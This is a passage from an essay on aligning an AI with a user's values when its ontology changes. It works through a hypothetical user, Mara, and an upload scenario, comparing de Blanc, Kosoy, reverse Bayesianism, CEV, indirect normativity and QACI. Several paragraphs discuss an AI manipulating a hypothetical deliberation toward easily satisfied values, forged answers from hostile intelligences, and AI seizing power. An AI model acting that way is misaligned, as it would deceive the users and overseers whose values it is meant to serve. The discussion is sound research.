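Renaming the states doesn't affect the method's results, and two models with the same structure match exactly. De Blanc also suggests that programmers could translate the utility function into a family of ontologies before switching the agent on, which suits a cut-off because it needs no later reaction from the user. But he calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies. It also requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same.

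### A third state for the man at number four

The simulated town is a bigger change than the extra square in the corridor, which is much like the squares beside it. Suppose Mara's model has two states for the man at number four: healthy, worth 1, and dead, worth 0. The machine phones him every morning. He picks up on 90% of mornings if he is healthy, and a relative clearing the house picks up on 10% if he is dead. For simplicity, his state never changes. The new model adds a third state, uploaded, which is also permanent and in which the upload picks up on 90% of mornings.

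Three new states have to share two old ones. If the upload shares with the healthy man, translating either of them to the old state and back returns the same state only half the time. That loses 1 bit for each, or 2 bits in all, and there is no other loss because both answer the phone equally often. If the upload shares with the dead man, the sharing also loses 2 bits, and the phone calls add about 3.1 more, mainly because the old model then predicts that the upload will pick up on 10% of mornings instead of 90%. No map loses less than 2 bits, so the upload maps to "healthy" and gets a utility of exactly 1.

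Suppose the machine knocks on the door instead of phoning. A healthy man opens it on 90% of mornings, and the relative opens it on 10% whether the man is dead or uploaded. The same calculation now gives the upload a utility of 0, although nothing about the man or Mara has changed.

If the upload answers on exactly half the mornings, two maps tie for best. One gives him a utility of about 0.89 and the other about 0.11, and an even split fits worse than either. The search returns whichever it reaches. With all twelve neighbours and a garden worth 8, the upload plan scores about 19 under the first map and about 9 under the second, while the ordinary plan scores 17. Whether the machine builds the town would therefore depend on the search's random starting point.

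The deeper problem is that φ depends only on how states behave, not on what Mara values. She would get the same map whether she cared about minds or bodies, even though the question is whether resemblance over the telephone matters to her. De Blanc mentions this problem at the end of his paper, where he imagines a single model in which the designer gives utilities for only some of the states and the agent has to generalise to the rest. He leaves that for others to solve.

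### Adding detail to an old ontology

A machine could instead keep the ontology in which its user's values make sense, and treat better physics as extra detail. Kosoy takes this approach for agents that care about things they can't observe.

A simpler way to handle such agents is to score each observation by the average utility of the worlds that would produce it. If open curtains at number nine mean an 0.8 probability that the family is well, and a well family is worth 1 and an ill one 0, then open curtains are worth 0.8. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives three reasons against this. First, the average mixes worlds in which the family is well with worlds in which it is ill, whereas a guarantee that the machine has learned something should hold in the actual world. Second, assumptions that make learning practical may be natural for a utility function about people but make little sense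 for one about curtains. Third, agents with different senses would have no common terms in which to share a goal, since Mara sees curtains and the machine sees pixels.

Kosoy's alternative assigns utility to the hidden states of a coarse model. The model leaves a great deal open by allowing ranges of probabilities, as her theory of programs does. Suppose that in Mara's coarse model, a sick neighbour who sees a doctor recovers with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The probability might be 0.7 in a detailed model with bacteria and antibiotics, and 0.6 in another with viruses. Both refine the coarse model. The machine's hypotheses are all such refinements, and it learns from observation which is right. Every refinement still contains the states "sick" and "well", so Mara's utilities apply to it without translation. Kosoy notes that the coarse model could also use exact probabilities throughout.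 However, this would conflict with the agent's freedom to choose if the model is to describe the world without giving the agent a special place in it.

The coarse model must not rule out any observation in advance. A model in which nobody speaks after their own funeral can't be refined to fit a phone call from a dead person in the simulated town. Such a call would put the machine back in the crisis it was meant to avoid. Wide ranges prevent this, but they also make the model less informative about the strange cases.

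Kosoy writes that someone who cares about people has a model of what a person is, with many free parameters, and that anything within those parameters is a person. An upload is a person if the parameters allow, for example, the thinking part to be made of silicon. Mara had only ever met people made of flesh, so her past doesn't show whether they do. Two refinements could agree on everything the machine will ever observe, yet one could put the upload in the state "well" and the other in the state "dead". The machine would then have to choose between them by simplicity. This is still an improvement on de Blanc's map, because the boundary belongs to Mara's concept of a person and doesn't move when the machine switches from phoning to knocking.

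### Does utility need a base of complete worlds?

Kosoy wrote this in a discussion with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, who doubts that utility needs a fixed set of basic states. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against the view that a rational agent's preferences are a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. He prefers Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which the agent directly values events such as "the beans survive". Events need not be sets of complete worlds, and there may be no complete worlds, because someone can always add another detail to a description.

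The values have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, and V and P are the agent's values and probabilities, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

This formula seems suited to preferences with gaps, but it hardly restricts the value of anything the person thought very unlikely. Mara can value "my neighbour is healthy" at 10 without deciding everything that could make it true. When she hears of uploads, the event splits into healthy in a living body and healthy as an upload, and the two values, weighted by probability, must average 10. Suppose she thinks that only one healthy neighbour in a million is an upload. The average is 10 if both parts are worth 10, but also if uploads are worth −100 and embodied neighbours 10.00011.

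Demski's other argument is about what an agent can calculate. Suppose an agent's utility is 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. No program can establish from a finite number of days that the button will stay unpressed forever, so this utility can't be computed from a description of history. An agent that values events needs only a probability that it will press the button, which it can revise every day.

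Kosoy agreed in a later review that the ontology problem is real, but she thought the framework gives at best a hint of a solution. It leaves open what language the events are in and how observations change their values. She also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and offered her own theory of programs as proof that utility functions can survive a change of ontology.

Demski's hardest case for the user involves two ontologies, neither of which refines the other. In one, borrowed from classical economics, individuals value only their own pleasure, and the market sets the exchange rate between one person's pleasure and another's. In the other, which he calls the hippie ontology, people and things have good or bad energy and can be on the same wavelength. Someone might draw values from both. Reconciling them takes philosophical work, and Demski sees no reason to assume that this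 work ever ends in a utility function over a definite set of things.

Kosoy asked why a theory of ideal agents should have to reconcile them. Humans are only partly coherent, and she would model them as having preferences that change over time. The AI would have to learn how those preferences change, as it learns any other fact. This is a reasonable division of labour, but Mara's views on uploads could change in different ways depending on what she heard about them, and somebody would have to choose which change counts. Demski's picture better describes a person who is still making up her mind. It also implies that the philosophical work was unfinished in March, and that the AI would have to do it without her after that.

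### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists have given the most exact account of what stays the same when a person discovers new possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) describes this kind of discovery, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning evidence rules possibilities out.

A state can be defined by the outcome each act would have, so two acts and two outcomes make four states. Discovering a third outcome, as Europeans did with syphilis after Columbus, raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two. Fermi's nuclear chain reaction was a new act that could bring about familiar outcomes, such as electricity and explosions. People can also discover links between familiar acts and outcomes. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, which bred the mosquitoes that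 carry yellow fever.

At each stage of awareness, the person obeys the usual axioms of expected utility. She can compare any two options, and her comparisons are transitive. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order, and getting a better outcome in a state she considers possible improves an act. She also isn't indifferent between everything. Further axioms connect one stage to the next:

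- **Invariant risk preferences.** She ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as she did before.
- **Awareness consistency.** If two acts have the same results as each other in every new state, she ranks them as she ranked their results in the old states.
- **Projection consistency.** When a new act splits the old states, her trade-offs between two old states carry over to the groups of new states that replace them.

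Karni and Vierø prove from these axioms that the person's new utility function gives the old outcomes the same values as before, up to a harmless change of scale, and that the ratios between the probabilities of the old states stay the same. Any probability assigned to the new states comes from the old ones in proportion to their earlier probabilities.

Suppose a hospital offers to treat the man at number four. If he stays at home, he will certainly remain ill, an outcome Mara values at 7. In March she knew of three possible outcomes of the treatment. She then learns of a fourth, in which the hospital saves him by uploading him.

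| Outcome of treatment | Utility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 10 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Ill | 7 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Dead | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Uploaded | u | not considered | 0.20 |

The probabilities of the old outcomes stay in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. Before the discovery, treatment was worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 8.1, which is better than staying at home. Afterwards it is worth 6.48 + 0.2u, which is better only if u is more than 2.6. The axioms allow u to be 10 or 0, and they don't fix the new outcome's probability at 0.20. If that probability were 0.05, treatment would be the better choice unless u were below about −14.

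*Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2018) shows that a new outcome can reverse a person's preferences among the available actions in any way, even if an observer knows exactly how she ranks the outcomes. This result depends on how Karni and Vierø construct states, and the paper doesn't dispute that the ratios should stay constant. *Reverse Bayesianism: A Clarification and Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2018) loosens the theory further by letting a discovery rule out states that the person used to consider possible.

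Karni and Vierø defend leaving the new probabilities open by pointing out that orthodox Bayesian theory doesn't specify anyone's starting probabilities either. Economists derive those from the person's choices, and they can derive the new probabilities from the choices she makes after learning about the new outcome. Those choices would also reveal u. This defence works for an economist who can still observe the person's choices, but the cut-off excludes any choices Mara makes after she hears about uploads.

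### When the old odds should change

Some philosophers deny that even the ratios should always persist. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You think an affair is four times as likely as a warm friendship. Then someone suggests that the two of them were planning your surprise party, which had never occurred to you. This should make an affair less likely relative to friendship, though you had already considered both. The example, apart from the invented odds, comes from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. They make the same point about physics, where learning of special relativity changed scientists' relative confidence in claims they already understood about the speed of light.

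Adding detail to old possibilities can also change their probabilities. In another of their examples, you are wondering whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language. It occurs to you that the language might be easy or hard. The owner is a simple-minded man who probably picks films with easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than it did before.

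Steele and Stefánsson consider several replies. A defender of constant ratios could say that "they are having an affair" is a different proposition once the party is on the list, so no old odds have changed. They answer that this protects the rule in an ad hoc way and makes it much less interesting. A defender could also say that you already had everything you needed to guess that the film was a thriller, and have only corrected a lapse in reasoning. They reply that you hadn't thought of language as something that could make a film difficult, and that becoming aware of it supplied the connection you were missing. The most careful reply divides the episode into two steps. First you become aware of the new possibility and the old ratios stay the same, and then you learn something that changes them, but nothing happens between the steps to prompt the second one.

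Steele and Stefánsson also test a weaker rule. Under this rule, if you assume that your old list was complete, your new probabilities should equal your old ones. When you have only added detail, the old list still covers everything, so the rule keeps every old probability fixed and fails in the cinema example. They leave open whether it holds when the new possibility lies outside the old list. They still expect the ratio between two old probabilities to stay the same when the new possibility isn't evidence for one over the other.

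*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) raises a problem for a precise version of that last idea. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who lives there too, and you hear singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then you realize there might be another tenant. If the ratio between "Bob" and "a tenant" can't change, the other tenant must get a probability of zero, which is absurd. The sensible response keeps the landlord and Bob equal, for instance at 0.4 each, and gives the other tenant 0.2, so the probability that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6. A version of the rule that Steele and Stefánsson proposed in an earlier draft gives this answer, because the singer being the other tenant is incompatible with it being the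 landlord or Bob.

If you believe that a fair ten pence coin always has a lion on the tails side, you give heads, tails and lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. The restricted rule again keeps heads and lion equal. If they get 0.4 each and Stonehenge gets 0.2, tails gets 0.6, so learning about the engraving has made you treat a fair coin as biased. The right answer keeps heads at 0.5 and takes Stonehenge's probability only from lion. The two cases have exactly the same form, so no rule that depends only on the form of your old probabilities can handle both.

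Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered, and that these attitudes settle what should change when the possibilities come to mind. If Bob lives in what looks like communal accommodation, a second tenant would mildly surprise you. If he shares a small flat with his landlord, and you have stayed there many times without anyone mentioning a second tenant, you would be astonished to learn of one. Your reactions differ because of attitudes you had before you thought of a second tenant. Mahtani does not try to extend this account to radically new concepts or to experiences that transform a person, and uploads may involve both.

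### Putting a value on the unknown

Another response gives the decision-maker an attitude to the unknown as a whole. In Karni and Vierø's first theory, she behaves at every stage as if her list of possibilities were complete, however often she has been wrong. Their *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) adds an outcome x, meaning "none of the above".

One example is a choice between an established medicine and a newly approved one. Each can succeed, fail, or have an effect that nobody has imagined, called x. Three possible outcomes for each medicine give nine states, and only four of them are fully describable. A person can't sensibly bet on receiving x in a state where nothing new is discovered, because nobody could deliver it. She can accept a promise of "whatever we discover" in the states where a discovery occurs. Her preferences among such promises show how much utility she attaches to x.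 That utility is low if she fears the unknown and high if it excites her, and if she is excited enough, she may choose the new medicine because it could surprise her.

This gives Mara's machine something she could really have had in March. Suppose she had never heard of uploads but put a probability of 0.2 on the treatment ending in a way she couldn't imagine. If she valued that unknown outcome, x, at 1, treatment would be worth 6.68 and she would keep the man at home. If she valued it at 5, treatment would be worth 7.48 and she would send him in.

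However, the single value assigned to x has to cover a simulated town, an unheard-of cure and an unheard-of plague. If x turns out to be an upload, the theory doesn't require the upload to inherit x's value, because the axiom about stable risk preferences covers only the outcomes the person already knew. A discovery can decrease or increase the person's sense of how much remains unknown. Mapping a new region of the Earth leaves fewer to find, while discovering the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had thought to ask.

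In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) defends "something else" as part of orthodox Bayesianism. On this view, new possibilities add detail to a general one the person already had. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make sense of "something else" in general, because she would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities to understand what is left over. They concede that people can have degrees of belief in all sorts of somewhat abstract propositions.

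Even if Mara assigns a value to "something else", that value restricts only the probability-weighted average of the possibilities it includes. Suppose she values it at 3, and it turns out to consist of a cure worth 10 with probability 0.3 and uploading with probability 0.7. Jeffrey and Bolker's formula then gives uploading a value of 0, because 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. If "something else" also includes the plague, many pairs of values for the plague and uploading give the same average.

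### What consistency settles

A machine that respects awareness consistency can still make some choices that involve uploads. Suppose a second hospital also treats the man, with the same chance of uploading him in the same circumstances, but its other results are worse, so that before the discovery its treatment was worth 7.1 rather than 8.1. After the discovery, treatment is worth 6.48 + 0.2u at the first hospital and 5.68 + 0.2u at the second. The first is better whatever u is, because the 0.2u term is the same for both. The machine can therefore choose between the hospitals using only Mara's old values, but it can't decide whether to send him to either of them.

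The simulated town involves the second kind of choice, since only one of the two plans includes uploads. Mara's machine can count an upload as a healthy neighbour, a dead one or anything in between and still satisfy the axioms.

Mahtani's two cases suggest why further axioms of the same kind wouldn't help. Mara's plain goal and bodily goal coincided until March, just as "a tenant" and "Bob" referred to the same singer. When uploads appear, her old value of 10 for a healthy neighbour can be extended to them according to either goal. Two users could have identical values for everything they had considered by March and still differ about uploads, because one would have been delighted to hear the man's voice from a server and the other would have been horrified.

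## Asking the past user about the new situation

Those two users would have given different answers if somebody had described uploads to them before the cut-off. Superimitation, which works from the user's whole policy, treats hypothetical answers like these as evidence about the user's goals. Other proposals would have the AI do whatever a hypothetical Mara decides.

### What Fred would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B would help him more by handing him that box. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He proposes that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the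 people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

The process starts from people's actual minds, which the AI might know from a complete readout of their brains. The improvements to those minds are hypothetical. Yudkowsky describes the calculation that leads from the minds to the results only as "something complicated". The AI acts on the results only as far as it can predict them and people's volitions largely agree.

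He also considers a gap much like Mara's. Suppose we ask Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different possible Freds would come out of this education with different designs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Yet some of his present wishes apply without any education. He has no idea what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. In March, Mara would have objected just as readily to a machine that ground up her street for computer parts. The simulated town is a harder case because she could plausibly accept it or object to it.

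Yudkowsky suggests three measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, which is high if half the ways Mara might learn about uploads leave her in favour of the town and half leave her against it. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would be equally furious with the machine whether or not it built the town. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. We can use these measures to show that an answer is shaky, but we first need some way of producing the answer.

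### A copy of Mara with all the time she needs

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a process exactly. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. Christiano wanted to leave the philosophy to somebody with more time than people worried about a catastrophe have, so his definition creates such a person.

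The definition starts from a fixed record of what Mara saw and heard and what she did in response. It uses the simplest program that reproduces this record to represent her, and places her in a hypothetical setting with a very powerful computer and no deadline. She could use the computer to study, test arguments, run models of whole societies, or consult copies of herself. The process ends when she submits a utility function, which the AI then adopts.

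Nobody has to carry out this process. The definition specifies a result, just as "the trillionth digit of pi" specifies a digit that most people will never see, and the AI acts on its best guess about that result. The AI could be almost sure, without simulating any of Mara's deliberation, that she wouldn't end up in favour of poisoned beans, but it would be much less sure about the town.

The program might be a poor copy of Mara, since a small error in a model of a brain could produce nonsense. Christiano replies that this fragility helps, because a broken model predicts the person's next actions badly and can quickly be ruled out by checking it against the record. This reply works for damage that would show in everyday life but, as with superimitation, it doesn't help to choose between two sound models of Mara that differ only about uploads.

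The AI might also try to influence the deliberation. In the most exact version, Mara's answer is a single number that measures how well things turned out, and the AI tries to make that number high. To produce it, she might write a procedure that calculates what the AI does, works out the effect on the street and scores it. The AI's choice then affects the number even though no message can enter the room, because her procedure calculates that choice. She wants this once she has made up her mind, but it would be dangerous any earlier. If she tried to predict the AI while she was still deciding what to value, the AI could have a reason to behave in whatever way would lead her to values that are easy to satisfy. To prevent this, the deliberation should take no input from outside and should not run any model of the AI until its values are settled. Mara herself would have to keep to the second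 rule.

Christiano considered this the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but not an adequate way to control an AI. He later worried that an AI might become able to seize power before it could reason well about such an abstract definition. He was also concerned that the hypothetical people in the definition live in circumstances very unlike those of any real person.

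### A week in which the file held a question

Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) is closer to real life because it replaces the room and the unlimited computer with an ordinary week from the user's own past. Leake explains it plainly in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a conversation between characters from an animated series. For Mara, it would work as follows.

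1. Shortly before March, Mara's computer generates a file of several gigabytes of random data. She looks at it, sees noise and gets on with her week. If it had contained a question, she would have spent the week answering it and then saved her answer.
2. The designers write a mathematical definition that picks out this file from all the universes a computer could generate.
3. The definition swaps the file for a question of exactly the same length, padded with zeros, and leaves everything else in that world as it was.
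4. It follows the altered world forward until Mara's answer appears.
5. If her answer puts a new question to herself, steps 3 and 4 start again with the new question. If it is a formula that gives every possible action a score, the process ends.
6. The AI looks for an action with a high score.

Mara and her world are fixed up to the moment the file appears. The file's contents and everything that follows from them are hypothetical.

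In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson work out the details of steps 2 to 4. To find the file, they use pairs of programs. One program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with a different file. A pair gets more weight if it is short and fast, and if the altered world has much the same past as the real one. To find the answer, they look for a signature calculated from both the question and the answer. The signature is about 268 megabytes long, which makes it very unlikely to turn up by accident. They also prefer the earliest match, because a later AI might fill the future with forged answers. Two large records, such as copies of Wikipedia, help to identify our world. One dates from before the file and the other from after it. Both are meant to predate the AI's launch, so the interval between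 them acts as a cut-off. Leake took the cut-off from PreDCA, the first version of superimitation.

The definition will sometimes find the wrong thing, so Leake and Persson combine the scores from all the places it finds. Suppose places with 70% of the weight really are Mara's week, and there she gives the simulated town 0.2 and a new clinic 0.8. Another 20% is garbage that averages 0.5 for everything. The last 10% belongs to some other intelligence that forged her file and gives the town 1 and the clinic 0. With a plain average, the town gets

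0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.34,

and the clinic gets 0.66. If the forger had 50% of the weight and Mara only 30%, these totals would be the other way round. Keeping every score between 0 and 1 stops a single forger from winning with one enormous number, but it can't help against a forger with most of the weight. Leake regards forgeries by hostile superintelligences as a harder problem than random errors, and suggests that a bargaining rule designed to resist threats might do better than an average.

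The designers don't have to say what a neighbour is made of. They only have to point at data on a computer and leave the definitions to the person who answers. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, named after the group where Leake and Persson did this work, argues that this makes QACI easier than telling an AI to make diamonds, which would need a definition of "diamond" that survives any change in physics. But the person who answers has all the power. If the people in the interval wanted diamonds above everything else, the AI would make diamonds.

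The same feature avoids the difficulty of separating Mara's wants from her mistakes. Nobody has to infer a goal from her behaviour, because the machine acts on her final answer as given. But if that answer contains a mistake, the machine acts on the mistake too.

QACI also has the user score actions rather than worlds. Leake and Persson considered having the user return an ordinary utility function and saw no advantage in it. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, is less certain that scoring actions is an adequate substitute, because maximising the expected value of a world might be a useful principle for organising a whole system.

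### Putting the simulated town to Mara

Leake and Persson suggest opening with a request for a good scoring of actions. The request doesn't mention uploads, and Mara has no idea how to write a formula for that. She has a week and a telephone, so she might find a mathematician to help her or ask the family at number nine what they would want, and her answer will then depend partly on whom she reaches.

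Suppose the first Mara and her mathematician settle on a formula that leaves the scoring to other Maras. For each action the machine might take, the formula predicts the likely result, describes it to another Mara and uses the score she gives. When the machine evaluates the simulated town, the calculation therefore includes a Mara who opens her file and reads a description of the town.

Mara has to learn what an upload is from that description. It might read: "Your twelve neighbours would move to an exact copy of the street, where nobody falls ill. They would remember everything and could still talk to you." Or it might read: "A machine would scan your twelve neighbours' brains, which would destroy their bodies. Programs would then behave as your neighbours used to." Both descriptions fit the same plan. Suppose she would give the town 0.8 after reading the first and 0.2 after the second,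 and the ordinary plan 0.6 either way. The machine then builds the town if she reads the first and leaves the neighbours alone if she reads the second.

Removing the loaded words would not make the descriptions neutral, because Mara has to decide whether an upload would still be her neighbour, and each description assumes an answer. In the first, the neighbours move house, while in the second they are gone and something else behaves like them. A writer could put "opinions differ on whether these would be your neighbours", but would then have to choose what order to report the opinions in and how much space to give them. People can correct a slanted description of something they already have a concept of, as Mara could with her garden, but she knows about uploads only from a film and some talk on the radio.

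In QACI, the real file was noise, so a Mara who finds a question in it can work out that she is in the hypothetical and may exist only as part of a calculation. Leake considers whether learning this could drive the user mad, and replies that some people understand the idea well enough to carry on sensibly. For most questions it would just be a distraction, but this Mara has to judge whether people who exist only in a computer are really people, moments after learning that she may be one. If she feels as alive as ever, she may take that as proof that uploads are alive too, though a program with no feelings would report the same thing. The real Mara had no such experience in March, so a verdict based on it reflects the method as much as her own views.

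### Preferences that form during the answer

Wording also affects preferences other than patients' views of a treatment. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second group of 155 students chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

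The order of questions can matter as much as their wording. In Hyman and Sheatsley's 1948 US survey, 36% of people said the country should let in Communist reporters from abroad and allow them to send home the news as they saw it. When the interviewer first asked whether a Communist country such as Russia should let in American reporters, 73% said yes to the question about Communist reporters.

The two results call for different responses. The students' answers changed although the two descriptions contained the same facts, and most people would count this as a mistake. The survey is less clear, because the earlier question reminded people of fairness, which many of them already cared about, and their second answers may have been better. An AI that found both answers in Mara's policy would have to know which kind of case this was.

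*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, offers an explanation that covers both. A preference only ranks one option above another. People build preferences out of reasons, and reasons draw on concepts such as health, honesty and beauty, which both describe and evaluate a thing. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, people first evaluate the options separately by each concept, then weigh those evaluations against each other in a way that suits the context (commensurate them), and then decide. The second stage can leave some options unranked. One of their examples is a person choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom.

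On this account, an interviewer who asks Mara only for a verdict on the town learns very little. She might judge it excellent for health, bad for gardens (nobody in it can eat her tomatoes) and troubling because nobody asked the neighbours. Each of these judgements draws on a concept she already had in March. If she gave the town a high mark after the first description because she thought only of health, and a low mark after the second because she thought only of death, a better interviewer would get her to consider all her concepts before giving any mark. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model of someone's preferences is unlikely to extend to new options in ways the person would endorse unless it includes the reasons for those preferences.

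The account also predicts where the interview will get stuck. Mara has to apply her concept of "healthy" to an upload, which has no lungs. If the concept doesn't settle whether an upload can be healthy, asking for her reasons won't help, because they depend on the same concept. There is also a gap at the weighing stage, because she never had to trade a neighbour's lifespan against a neighbour's body. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may have picked up much of the meaning of such concepts from the way people write. This could help a machine apply "healthy" as English speakers do, but the public's usage in March was no more settled about uploads than Mara's, and hers might have differed from it.

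### Can anyone ask without steering?

Asking several versions of a question and comparing the answers can reduce the question's influence. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggests showing the user every pair of actions in both orders and counting a preference only when the two answers agree. If Mara picks whichever plan comes first when she is unsure, she will choose the town once and the clinic once, and the machine can discard both answers. If she has a clear favourite, she will choose it both times. This method removes the effect of order within a pair, but it wouldn't remove the effect of a description that said "move" both times.

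The designers could also vary the wording. Suppose they write a hundred descriptions, and Mara would accept the town after 90% of those in which people move and 20% of those in which programs replace them. With fifty of each kind, she accepts it 55% of the time. With thirty of the first kind and seventy of the second, she accepts it 41% of the time. Under a majority rule, the outcome therefore depends on who chooses the mixture. Varying the wording is still useful because it shows that her answer changes with the description. If Mara rejected the town after all hundred, the designers would have much better grounds for saying that the verdict was hers.

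Comparison also treats all answers as equally good. In the 1948 survey, the two results average about 55%, which describes neither the people who had just thought about fairness nor those who hadn't.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experimenters can produce such circular preferences by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. One way to help this person is to work out what she would ask for after somebody explained the circle to her. If her request would vary wildly with the explanation, Arbital suggests using a simpler test, such as what she would pick from all three at once or what she would enjoy most. These tests are sensible for pizza, but for the town, Mara's enjoyment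 is hardly what matters, and her pick from a full list of plans would depend on how each one was described.

Another reply is to let the hypothetical Mara decide what to learn. Christiano's copy can look up whatever she likes, and a Mara in QACI can refuse to answer until she has asked herself or other people her own questions. This takes a lot of power away from the designers. For example, if she reads in a description that the neighbours will "move", she can ask what happens to their bodies.

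She can only ask about what occurs to her, though. She would probably think of pain, money and the neighbours' consent. She might not think to ask whether the owner of the servers could edit the residents' memories, or whether two copies of the same man could run at once. What she learns first will also affect what she asks next. In one version of the week she rings a doctor, who talks about the diseases that uploads would escape. In another she rings the vicar, who talks about souls. Each call leads her to different books, so by Friday the two Maras may disagree, which Yudkowsky would count as spread. Nobody has steered either of them on purpose, but her values in March didn't determine which of the two she rang.

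The designers can also fix the opening question before the AI runs. Leake uses this to answer the objection that an AI would ask whatever question made its user give the most convenient reply. In QACI, the designers choose the first question and the hypothetical users choose the rest, so the AI gains nothing by thinking up a manipulative one. This answers the objection as long as the definition identifies the right week and nobody launches another AI during that week. Leake lists the possibility of such a launch as an unsolved problem.

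A short, general opening question gives the designers much less influence, though it doesn't remove it entirely. Mara could even write the question herself in February. The earlier hypothetical Maras, who write the questions for the later ones, then decide how to describe the town, together with whoever helps them. This is an improvement because an explanation Mara chose for herself can more fairly be treated as hers than one a stranger wrote.

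Somebody or something still has to turn the plan into words that Mara can understand, and has to leave things out, because a full description of the town would take longer than a week to read. The designers choose which week it is. If it came just after an old friend's funeral, Mara might think more kindly of a street where nobody dies. They also choose how long she gets, what tools she has, and how to combine her answers when they conflict.

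### Whether the last Mara speaks for the first

More time should reduce these effects, since once Mara has heard from both the doctor and the vicar, her view depends less on which of them she rang first. Christiano's approach is to let the reflection run until it has probably settled down, which doesn't require a theory of what her values consist of. But Mara might settle on one view if she spends time with an uploaded friend and on another if she keeps reading horror stories about servers.

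After 500 weeks in Christiano's setting, Mara is nearly ten years older than she was at the cut-off, and she has spent those years in conditions that might change anybody. In QACI, 500 Maras each live through one week. Each starts as Mara was just before March, and only the text passes from one to the next. This is a strong point in QACI's favour, because none of them has time to become a different person.

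The text can still drift. A Mara who reads for 40 hours at 250 words a minute gets through 600,000 words, so the last in a line of 500 can read everything only if the others wrote about 1,200 words each on average. Even then, she has no time left to think. In practice she would rely on summaries. If each handover has a 1% chance of distorting something important, the chance that all 500 go well is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

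Leake's remedy is to arrange the calls in a large network, so that several Maras work on each step and later ones can notice when an earlier one has failed, for example because a truck hit her. If three Maras work on each step, their failures are independent, and the majority is right unless two of them go wrong, the chance of failure per step falls to about 0.03%, and the whole chain succeeds about 86% of the time. Independence is a reasonable assumption for truck accidents but less so for a moving phrase or a clever bad argument, because all three are the same person and what persuades one will tend to persuade the others. The notes most likely to survive the chain might therefore be the ones Mara finds most persuasive rather than the ones that are right.

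Leake also replies to the charge that QACI would lock in the values of a single week. Leake argues that a reasonable user would ask for a world in which people can go on reflecting and choosing for themselves, rather than list her current tastes. The user would lock in only the values that govern how her other values may change. Mara might well answer that each neighbour should decide about the town. People who live after the cut-off, and whom the machine can influence, would then fill the gap, so she would also have to say which kinds of influence are fair. She had never considered that question either, and her answer to it would come out of the same process.

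One could check the result by explaining it to Mara as she was at the start. Yudkowsky calls the distance between her and her extrapolated self short if she would readily agree, medium if she would need a long education first, and long if she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. This test catches some bad results, but at medium distance it depends on the teacher, because two different educations could lead her to accept opposite conclusions. For long distances, he would give extrapolated selves more power to forbid than to command. A distant Mara who warned against the town could stop it for reasons that nobody in March would understand, while one who demanded it would have to meet a much higher standard. This suits plans that can wait, but for a neighbour who is dying, deciding against the town is as final as building it.

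## Leaving gaps open: caution, incomplete preferences and deference

Mara may spend a week answering questions, but she still ends by giving every plan a score, and the machine acts on those scores. Other designs don't need a complete answer. When Mara's values don't settle a choice, the machine asks somebody, holds back, or leaves the decision to later generations.

### When a concept splinters

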